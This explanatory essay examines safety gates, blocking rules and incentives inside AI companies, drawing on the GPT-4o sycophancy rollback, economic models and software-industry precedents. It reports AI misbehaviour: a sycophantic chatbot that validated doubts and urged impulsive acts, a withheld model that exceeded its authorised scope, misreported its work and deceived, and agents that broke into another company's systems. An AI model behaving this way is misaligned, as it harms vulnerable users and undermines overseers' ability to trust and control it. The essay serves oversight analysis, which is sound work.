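# Blocking rules and safety gates inside AI companies: how they align product and research teams with safety, and what they cost

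## What are blocking rules and safety gates, and why would an AI company need them?

A blocking rule stops one team's work until that work meets a stated safety condition. A safety gate is a fixed point in the development or release of an AI model where someone applies such a rule and decides whether the work continues. A gate can hold up a training run, keep a new model from the company's own employees or delay a public release. By early 2025 AI companies had such gates for some dangers but not others, and a ChatGPT update released that spring posed a danger that no gate covered.

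### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

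OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways. It ran fixed sets of test questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety evaluations that dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user could do. Experts spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of users then received the new version in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of people on the old one. Results on the fixed tests were generally good and the A/B users liked the new version, but some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its written standard for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. The company gave the test results and user data more weight than the testers' impression and released the update.

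A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The winning candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to validate people, and three employees recalled the team setting up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but if the employees are right, the team's warning was much more specific than "slightly off".

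Both accounts attribute the problem to a training signal that OpenAI had added, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement. In its first post on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company rolled back only to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself counted among the sycophantic ones. It did so because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

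In its second post, OpenAI said the launch was the wrong call. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (confidently making things up), deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. Until then, the company wrote, it had mostly used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress.

The clearest sign that this has changed came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to the user. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that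 it was more deceptive than its predecessor. These are behavioural faults, and deception was on the 2025 list. It is hard to tell whether the old promise or a summer of security incidents contributed more to the decision.

Sycophancy seems to have declined. OpenAI says it fell by more than two-thirds in GPT-5, the next default model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers have also found OpenAI's newer models safer in conversations with vulnerable people. Not all users who had enjoyed GPT-4o wanted the improvement. When OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring the model, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among people who found its successor cold.

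### What each team gets credit for

Nobody needed to be careless for the update to ship. Product teams turn models into products people use, and by April 2025 an important measure of their success at OpenAI was the share of users who returned daily or weekly. Research teams train the models and try to make each one more capable than the last. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before his team began counting users, what mattered was whether the researchers' demonstrations impressed people. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, build safeguards and watch for misuse. The harm they prevent does not appear on any dashboard.

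OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledges that safety is "harder to measure, and thus harder to be optimized" than an ability such as solving maths problems. In late 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* still described the company's measurements as proxies for whether models behave as intended, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet.

Timing makes this worse, because an A/B test shows quickly whether users like a new version, while the harm from a chatbot that agrees with everything can take weeks or months to become apparent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations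 for signs of distress.

Harm is also hard to detect when it is rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The chatbot may or may not have contributed to their condition. A test on 10,000 users would include about seven of them, and counting thumbs-up ratings would not identify them.

The measure of success can even improve while users become worse off. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits for a month. On average, the people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't prove that heavy use did the damage, since lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more. But a product team can't tell from a rise in daily use alone whether users are better off. The pressure to raise daily use continued.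 In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has ruled on the allegation.

There is also a serious safety argument for releasing products quickly. OpenAI argues that companies learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, so deployment helps safety more than it hinders it. The April update gives this view some support, because ordinary users exposed within three days what the whole review had missed. But the argument depends on the harm appearing quickly and on the company being able to withdraw the product. It works for problems with how a chatbot talks to people, but much less well for a model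 that has broken into someone else's computers.

When a company decides whether to continue a piece of work, the people who gain from going faster usually have good numbers, while the people with doubts often have only an impression. With a blocking rule, the company has already settled what must be true for the work to continue. The rule may also change what other teams choose to work on in the months before the decision.

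### Rules, gates, advice and waivers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a plain example of a blocking rule. The company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The rule specifies everything a blocking rule needs: the work that stops, the event that stops it and the condition for starting again.

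A blocking rule does little unless someone has to apply it at a specific point, called a safety gate. OpenAI now requires a safety review at two such gates, one before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

An advisory gate is a review that the people who want to proceed can overrule. The vibe check of April 2025 was advisory because the Model Behavior team could say that HH felt wrong but could not stop it from shipping. It can be hard to tell an advisory gate from a blocking one from outside the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, so even the rule about "High" models, which sounds firm, is partly advisory.

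A waiver is a recorded permission to pass a gate without meeting its condition. Suppose OpenAI had required a sycophancy test before every launch, and the test was not ready on 24 April 2025. An executive could have granted a waiver by signing a note that allowed the release, gave reasons and set a date by which the team had to run the test. The gate would still apply to later launches, and anyone could later count the exceptions. OpenAI's actual process was looser, because it set no condition on sycophancy that would have required a waiver.

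The promise that followed is harder to classify because it makes bad behaviour a reason to block a launch but sets no threshold. It calls for "weighing" test scores against testers' impressions, so how firmly it binds depends on who weighs them.

### Where a gate can stand

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text. A gate at this point stops a model before it exists, so the evidence for the decision has to come from earlier models and the state of the company's safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an early stop of this kind, in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

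Next the company trains the raw model to imitate good answers and then puts it through reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL run, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The thumbs-up signal caused its harm during RL. RL is also risky because models in newer runs often have tools and can execute code, so a badly behaved model can act on the world while it is still in training.

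A safety gate can apply before an RL run starts or while it is under way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. During a run, the company tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step and uses them to help decide whether to continue. Its RL guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, also recommend blocking thresholds based on whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since a model that does may behave differently in real use.

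Internal deployment means that a company's own staff use a model for practical work, before or without a public release. A model at this stage may gain access to the wider internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report from IT之家. External release, to customers or the general public, comes last.

A gate only at external release would miss problems with models that a company uses internally. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while working on a cybersecurity test. Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents of this kind involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

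### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of the blocking rules that AI companies have made public appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies that specify the safeguards required when a model has dangerous capabilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The first framework dates from September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

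Most of these frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A "High" model needs sufficient safeguards against misuse before release, while a "Critical" model needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

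Some AI companies have a framework but no blocking rule. METR found that, of twelve companies, nine had policies that set conditions for halting deployment and eight had policies that set conditions for halting development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Frameworks are also narrow by design. OpenAI published a new version of its framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and a risk qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Sycophancy builds up slowly, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it, so there was no reason under the framework to stop the update. Only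 testers had a reason to stop it, and the company was free to set aside their objections.

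## How does a blocking rule change what other teams work on?

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's product and research teams had little reason of their own to work on sycophancy, because no launch depended on it. The usual remedy for neglected work is to reward it, but this often fails when the work is hard to measure. Economists' explanation for that failure also helps show what a blocking rule can do that a bonus can't.

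### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Pay influences how employees divide their time among their duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with teachers. A school can test its pupils' basic skills but has no good test of their curiosity or creative thinking. Critics of paying teachers according to test scores argue that teachers will teach more of what is on the test and less of everything else, so education may get worse even if scores rise.

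In a simple version of the model, an employee divides her effort between two tasks. The employer can measure the first, perhaps with some error, but can't measure the second at all. It pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. Work tires her more as her total hours grow, and an hour of either task is equally tiring. As long as α is above zero, she will put every extra hour into the first task, because it pays more. An employer that needs both tasks done therefore has to set α to zero and pay a flat salary, even if it can measure the first task perfectly.

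A flat salary can work because people don't need a bonus for every hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employees will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it among tasks as the employer wishes. This probably describes many engineers, some of whom care about safety without being paid to. A strong reward for speed can draw even these engineers away from safety work.

Tasks don't always compete hour for hour, so the paper also gives a more general formula for the best bonus on the measurable task:

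α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort becomes a burden to the employee, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort she takes from the second task for each unit she adds to the first. The denominator reduces the bonus if she dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ₁²).

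The numerator matters most here. It is the value of the extra feature work minus the value of the safety work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour of feature work is worth $1,000 to an AI company but displaces half an hour of safety work worth $1,600 an hour. The numerator is $1,000 minus $800, or $200, so the company should pay only a small bonus for features. If the safety work were worth $2,400 an hour, the numerator would be minus $200, and the company would do better to discourage extra feature work. Nobody knows what an hour of safety work is worth, so a company can easily leave the displaced safety work out of the calculation.

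An AI company is unlikely to stop rewarding growth, but it could assign growth and safety work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best arrangement in their model puts the tasks that are hardest to monitor in one job and the easiest in another. The employer can then strongly reward the easily monitored work without drawing effort away from the rest. Separate safety teams fit this pattern. But the arrangement requires tasks that can be separated, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that a factory worker on piece rates may always be able to trade care for speed. The GPT-4o update had the same problem. The training signal that pleased users also made the model flatter them, so preventing flattery could not be split off as another team's job.

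The employer can also restrict the competing activity. A company that wants its staff to concentrate may forbid all personal phone calls, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives," and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. The restricted activity may still be valuable. In one of their examples, the employer forbids the more valuable of two outside activities because employees would spend too much time on it.

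The cited evidence comes mostly from sales. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the model, but a sales force is quite different from a laboratory whose staff may have strong views about the risks of what they are building.

### What a block does to the value of speed

Under a blocking rule, a product can't be released until both its capability work and its safety work are finished, so the product team gains no benefit from finishing the capability work first. A bonus for safety work doesn't have this effect, because the team can decline it and will do so whenever an early launch is worth more.

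Suppose a release needs 200 engineer-weeks of capability work and 80 of safety work. The company has 20 capability engineers and five safety engineers, so the capability work takes 10 weeks and the safety work takes 16. Without a gate, the release goes out at week 10 with 50 of the 80 engineer-weeks of safety work done. With a gate, it waits until week 16 unless some capability engineers help with the safety work.

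| Situation | Capability engineers who move | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | None | Week 10 |
| Gate, and nobody moves | None | Week 16 |
| Gate, and movers are as productive as the safety engineers | 2.1 | Week 11.2 |
| Gate, and movers are half as productive | 3.3 | Week 12 |

If everyone can do either kind of work, 25 engineers share 280 engineer-weeks and finish in 11.2 weeks. If movers are half as productive on safety, the two jobs finish together when 200/(20 − m) equals 80/(5 + m/2), where m is the number who move. That gives 3.3 movers and a release at week 12. (A third of an engineer is someone who splits her time.)

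Without a gate, moving those 3.3 engineers would delay the launch from week 10 to week 12, so the head of product would have good reason to refuse. With the gate, the same move brings the launch forward from week 16 to week 12, so the head of product should ask for it. The gate creates this incentive without requiring anyone to change their values or decide how much an hour of safety work is worth.

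The timing of the engineers' move matters in practice because 20 newcomers would get in one another's way. In theory, all 20 could finish the capability work at week 10, switch to safety and still clear the remaining 30 engineer-weeks by week 12. But if only five of them could be useful at once, the release would slip to week 14. A gate therefore does more good if teams know about it from the start of a project and can plan for it.

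Over a longer period, the gate gives the product side a reason to support the safety team's budget. Eight safety engineers would finish the 80 engineer-weeks of work in 10 weeks, and the gate would then cause no delay. The product side may decide that avoiding a six-week delay is worth paying three more salaries.

A gate can also encourage people to fix their own work. Anthropic trains its models on practice tasks called RL environments. When it froze changes to these environments for about a month in April 2026, it asked their owners to test and repair them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that a repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could go back into training.

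The incentive is strong but narrow. If the safety work needed only 40 engineer-weeks, five engineers would finish it in eight weeks and the gate would change nothing. Once a release meets the condition, the gate gives nobody a reason to make it safer still. It also exposes product managers to a risk they can't fully control, since a surprising test result can ruin their schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should never make two people answerable for the same task, because both then bear its risk. A gate comes close to doing this when it ties the product team's success to the safety team's results. The added risk may be justified, but it gives product managers a fair reason to want clear conditions that they can see early.

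### When more people don't help

The example holds only if people can estimate how much safety work remains and extra engineers can speed it up. That is roughly true of closing network connections, replacing old software or building a monitoring system, but much less true of an open research question, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions. A capability engineer who moves to a problem like that may contribute nothing for months, and may slow down the specialists who have to explain it to them.

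If transferred staff contribute nothing, the release stays at week 16, or waits until the five specialists find an answer. The product team can't help them, but it can argue for a weaker condition. If it persuaded the company to accept 50 engineer-weeks of safety work instead of 80, the launch would return to week 10, earlier than any transfer of staff could achieve. The block then delays the release and gives capable people a reason to argue against the test.

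The pressure can lead to cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography pupils the answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating. In a company, someone is more likely to propose a narrower test or a more lenient reading of a borderline result. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed an automated monitor's warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. It doesn't blame deadlines, and the reviewers may simply have been wrong, but it is easy to make this kind of mistake when the wrong answer is convenient.

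A product team can legitimately make the condition easier to meet by releasing less. If the unsolved problem concerns a model's use of the internet, the team can ship a version without internet access. That usefully changes the team's plans even though nobody has solved the problem.

A safety team whose approval everyone needs has its own incentive to exaggerate how much work remains, because doing so brings it more staff and influence. An outsider who can't judge the research will struggle to tell an exaggerated estimate from a careful one.

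Delay still has some value when adding people doesn't help solve the problem, because a dangerous model that stays inside the company can't harm the public. But in that case the gate only delays the release, and the company shouldn't expect it to produce a solution. It will have to fund the research some other way.

### When a fixed requirement beats a reward

A company could pay teams for each improvement in safety instead of setting a minimum. Governments face a similar choice between taxing pollution and limiting it. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches for any large organisation. The centre can set a price and let producers decide how much to supply, or it can order a fixed quantity. If the centre knew every cost and benefit, the two would give the same result.

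Even the engineers closest to a job may not know in advance how much time and money the most efficient method will take. If safety work proves harder than expected, a team that earns a reward for each improvement will do less of it. A team that faces a fixed requirement will still do the full amount, but with a greater burden, and at an AI company much of that burden is delay. The choice between a reward and a requirement depends on whether less safety work or the added burden would do more damage.

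Weitzman expresses the advantage of prices over quantities as

Δ = σ² · (B″ + C″) / 2C″²

σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of one more unit, and C″ is how steeply that cost rises as output grows. B″, which is negative, measures how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. Prices do better when Δ is positive. A fixed requirement does better when Δ is negative, which happens when the benefit of one more unit falls more steeply than its cost rises. The formula is an approximation that assumes fairly small uncertainty about costs. That assumption fits frontier AI poorly, so the formula is best used as a guide to which factors matter.

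His clearest illustration is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The organiser should order that number directly. Offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient in theory, but it could bring too few planes, which would be disastrous, or extra ones, which would be useless. Factories have the same problem with specialised parts. If a plant runs short of a particular ball bearing, machines and materials stand idle, and the loss is far greater than the value of the bearings.

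Some safety work may be worth little until it is complete. A test environment with one open route to the internet may be hardly better than an unsealed one, so a company should require a complete seal rather than reward progress towards one. Reducing factual errors is different, because each reduction helps users a little and no particular error rate separates safe from unsafe. On this reasoning, OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch has a weaker basis than its promise about deception, at least for ordinary uses of a chatbot.

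A result in one of Weitzman's footnotes seems especially relevant to AI. The case for a fixed requirement is stronger when safety is most valuable at the same time as it is hardest to achieve. A model with new hacking skills needs more safeguards, but they are harder to build because the model may be able to defeat them. A team rewarded for each safety improvement would cut back on safety just when the company needed more of it.

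A requirement can also be the better choice when harm is hard to measure. It is hard to record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can easily see whether the operator has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an AI company can check whether a monitor covers every agent much more easily than it can estimate how much harm the monitor prevents. The danger is that a team might treat installing the monitor as the goal, and so meet the requirement with one that detects very little.

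Rewards work better than a single rule when many independent teams can make similar improvements but some find the work easier, because those teams will do more of it. A company with 50 small products might sensibly pay teams for bug fixes. A single rule would demand the same effort from all 50 teams, even those that find the work very hard. Still, Weitzman observes that private firms almost never use internal prices to run their own divisions. Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale and went back to ordinary planning.

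Some software companies combine a price and a limit in an error budget, an allowance of failures that a team can use freely until it runs out and new releases stop. Another compromise is to let a team release now and catch up on safety later. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, studied a related arrangement in which firms can move their obligations between periods and know their future costs before the regulator does. In his model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than this arrangement. An executive who grants a waiver is in a similar position to the regulator, because the product team usually knows better than she does whether it will catch up.

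### Reserving computing power

Safety researchers need computing power, or compute, from specialised chips to train models and experiment on them. A company can reserve some for them so that they don't have to compete with product teams. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

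OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and OpenAI soon rehired him. Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work. He had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. The sixth person said the team had lacked chips from the start.

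The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Jan Leike, the team's other leader, publicly complained about "struggling for compute" when he resigned. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported a share of about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Given this evidence, OpenAI probably didn't treat the pledge as a firm commitment to the team.

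The wording makes it harder to say whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise. OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody explained the schedule to the team. The pledge might have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. A company that wants to look generous can also relabel ordinary work as safety research or hand over its slowest chips. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, the pledged share of the company's total would shrink with every later purchase.

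A reserve sets aside chips for research whether or not the research succeeds, which suits work with uncertain results. But product teams lose chips and get nothing in return, so they have no reason to help and will try to win the chips back at every budget round.

A gate might not have protected this team either. It was studying systems that didn't yet exist, so no launch depended on its results. Gates lead companies to put people and chips into whatever the next release has to pass, which may leave less of both for longer-term research, as in the teachers' case. When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike, they put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. A company that also wants the longer-term work has to reserve resources for it, preferably in a unit that anyone can check, such as chip-hours per quarter.

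### Paying executives for security

Microsoft has tried using pay to promote security. In 2023, hackers that American officials linked to China broke into senior US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's cloud service, and a federal review board later called the company's security culture inadequate. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress against its security plans. Brad Smith, the company's president, told a House committee the next month that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of those executives' bonuses. In August, Microsoft told all employees that security would count in their performance reviews.

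Microsoft's pay disclosure that autumn showed how small a part of an executive's pay a bonus can be. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and he received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, most of it in shares. In most years, growth affects a share price more than security does.

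Unlike a gate, tying pay to security gives executives a reason to think about security all year, not only when a launch is near. It also affects the people who decide how many engineers each team gets. But it rewards whatever the board can see, such as completed milestones, which executives often help to choose. A year without a serious breach may be the result of good work or luck. It is also hard to tell what Microsoft's new pay rules achieved, because the company introduced them alongside a large engineering programme with the same aim. OpenAI has proposed something similar for safety, which would include safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) in its leaders' performance reviews.

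### Moving engineers

Management can also reassign people directly. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were using far more autonomous agents than before. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated out of pretraining and RL to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

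Anthropic says it set strict exit criteria for each team, and that most teams had met them by early summer. The criteria made the transfer a kind of blocking rule, because product engineers had to finish the security work before they could go back to building products. In the earlier example, the gate made it worthwhile for a manager to move staff, whereas here the company ordered the move and used a gate to decide when staff could return.

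This was the sort of safety work that extra engineers can speed up. The company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired old systems. A good product engineer can learn much of this work fairly quickly. The same 150 people might have made little progress on detecting deception. Anthropic evidently expects to need more joint work of this kind, since many goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* depend on large efforts across departments.

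Teams transferred to security work get their old jobs back once they meet the exit criteria, so they have a reason to meet them as quickly as they can. This suits the company if the criteria are thorough, but if they are loose, engineers will leave behind work that looks complete and that the permanent security staff have to repair. Managers can also send the people they will miss least. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria or said how productive the transferred engineers were, so its account isn't enough to judge how well the transfer worked.

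In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real computer systems through a third party's test environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It says its internal security played no part in those incidents, and that the spring's work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The extra engineers had worked on weaknesses management already knew about, and the exit criteria could not cover any it had overlooked.

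## What happened when other industries made work wait for safety?

Anthropic's 2026 transfer of engineers is too recent to show whether stopping work in this way is worthwhile. Software companies, drug regulators and NASA have been making work wait for safety for much longer, and there is evidence of the results in some of these cases.

### Google's error budgets

Google's product developers get credit for releasing features quickly. Its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, get credit for preventing failures. These aims conflict because changes to a service cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018). Most teams reach an informal balance between speed and caution, but Google's *Embracing Risk* says that balance may depend on little more than which side negotiates better.

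An error budget replaces the negotiation with an allowance. Product managers set a target for how much of the time the service must work, and the failure that the target permits is the budget. For a target of 99.9% over 30 days, the calculation is:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes

43,200 minutes × (1 − 0.999) = 43.2 minutes

The service can therefore be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. A large service is rarely down everywhere at once, so Google usually counts failed requests instead. With the same target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them.

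Under Thurgood's policy for an example game service, if the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until it is back within its target. The only exceptions are security fixes and repairs for the most urgent class of bug. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires.

During a freeze, the policy requires developers to work on reliability if their own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget. They can keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network fault or another team's service whose releases are already frozen. They still can't release those features until the freeze ends, because the failures affected users whoever caused them.

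Developers have a reason to limit their own risk because a freeze delays their releases. Suppose a service has a budget of 43.2 minutes of downtime in any 30-day window and had a 30-minute outage nine days ago. The developers think a new feature has a one-in-four chance of causing a 20-minute outage. That would bring the total to 50 minutes and block their next releases for 21 days, until the older outage drops out of the window. Launching now therefore means about five days of delay on average. If three more days of testing would cut the risk to one in twenty, the average delay, including the testing, would fall to about four days, so they should test. If the budget were untouched, a 20-minute outage would not cause a freeze, and they could launch at once.

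The budget also restrains the reliability engineers. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that they no longer aim for zero outages, so they have little ground to object to a risky release while budget remains. But Google stresses that developers become "self-policing" only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

Google Cloud (2018) treats a full freeze as a last resort. A team whose budget is shrinking can first slow its releases or agree to spend more time on reliability. It can also loosen its reliability target. That makes sense for a game, whose players may prefer new features to a few extra minutes of service. If a safety rule allowed the same thing, a team could escape a block by redefining what counts as safe.

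All of this is Google's account of its own method, based on reasoning and experience rather than a comparison of teams with and without budgets. The reasoning is sound for failures that are frequent, minor and easy to count. An AI company could sensibly give a team a budget for wrong answers or refusals of harmless requests, but hardly for break-ins by its agents.

### Microsoft's Windows security push

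In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, attacked Microsoft's products and made some customers reconsider using its web server. That autumn a group of engineers working on the .NET programming tools paused development to learn about security and look for bugs, as Michael Howard, who trained them, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, told all employees that security was now the top priority.

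The Windows division stopped writing new code the following month. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that Microsoft planned to suspend work for one month on the next server version of Windows, later released as Windows Server 2003. More than 8,500 engineers stopped development to take training and search millions of lines of existing code for weaknesses. In July, Gates told customers that the halt had taken nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million (Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*).

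Other accounts differ on the length. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, gives 10 to 12 weeks, but his figure includes work on updates to two older versions of Windows. The cost comes to about $11,800 per engineer, which is plausible as two months' pay. That amount probably leaves out most of what Microsoft lost by releasing its products later.

The push came late in development partly by accident. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain that the server software was nearly finished when management decided to act, so engineers had to do in a few weeks work that should have been spread over the whole project. Microsoft then replaced the emergency push with a permanent process. At the planning stage, each product team gets a security adviser who tells it what requirements it will have to meet before release. Two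 to six months before the software is complete, a central security team that doesn't report to the product team carries out a Final Security Review.

Reviewers in this final check look again at bugs that someone first marked as security problems and later reclassified as harmless. Anthropic's experience with dismissed warnings suggests why this is worthwhile. The reviewers also try to break into major products, but Lipner and Howard don't regard this as the way to find the remaining bugs. If the reviewers find many this way, the product team is supposed to repeat the earlier work that should have caught them.

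The early results looked good. Microsoft compared the number of security bulletins, its public notices of flaws that needed fixing, before and after the new work:

| Product | Bulletins before | Bulletins after | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000, Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after release |
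| Exchange 2000, Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after release |

The Windows figures, which count only bulletins rated critical or important, fell by more than three-quarters. Products already in use did not improve as quickly. Thurrott found that Microsoft had issued 48 bulletins by mid-September 2002 and was on course to beat the previous year's record of 60.

Bulletin counts are a rough measure of security, because one bulletin can cover several flaws and the number depends on how hard outsiders look. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the two-month halt from the effects of the changes that followed. For example, the final review strongly affected which features Windows Server 2003 switched on by default, and attackers can't exploit a feature that isn't running. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but thought it was too early for firm conclusions.

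Security problems continued despite the improvement. In 2007 *What security push?*, a critique from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, accepted that Microsoft's code had improved but pointed to serious flaws in its newest software, including one that closely resembled a flaw the company had known about for years. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who contributed to Microsoft's 2022 retrospective, thought exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than 20 years earlier, but that there were more places to look for them. In 2024 security was still enough of a problem that Microsoft tied executives' pay to it.

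The case supports a temporary stop at an AI company when engineers already know what kinds of fault they are looking for and can learn to fix them. It also suggests managers should expect a stop to overrun. But Microsoft dominated the market for desktop operating systems and could make customers wait. An AI company whose customers can switch models in an afternoon takes a bigger commercial risk by stopping.

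### Approval boards in software delivery

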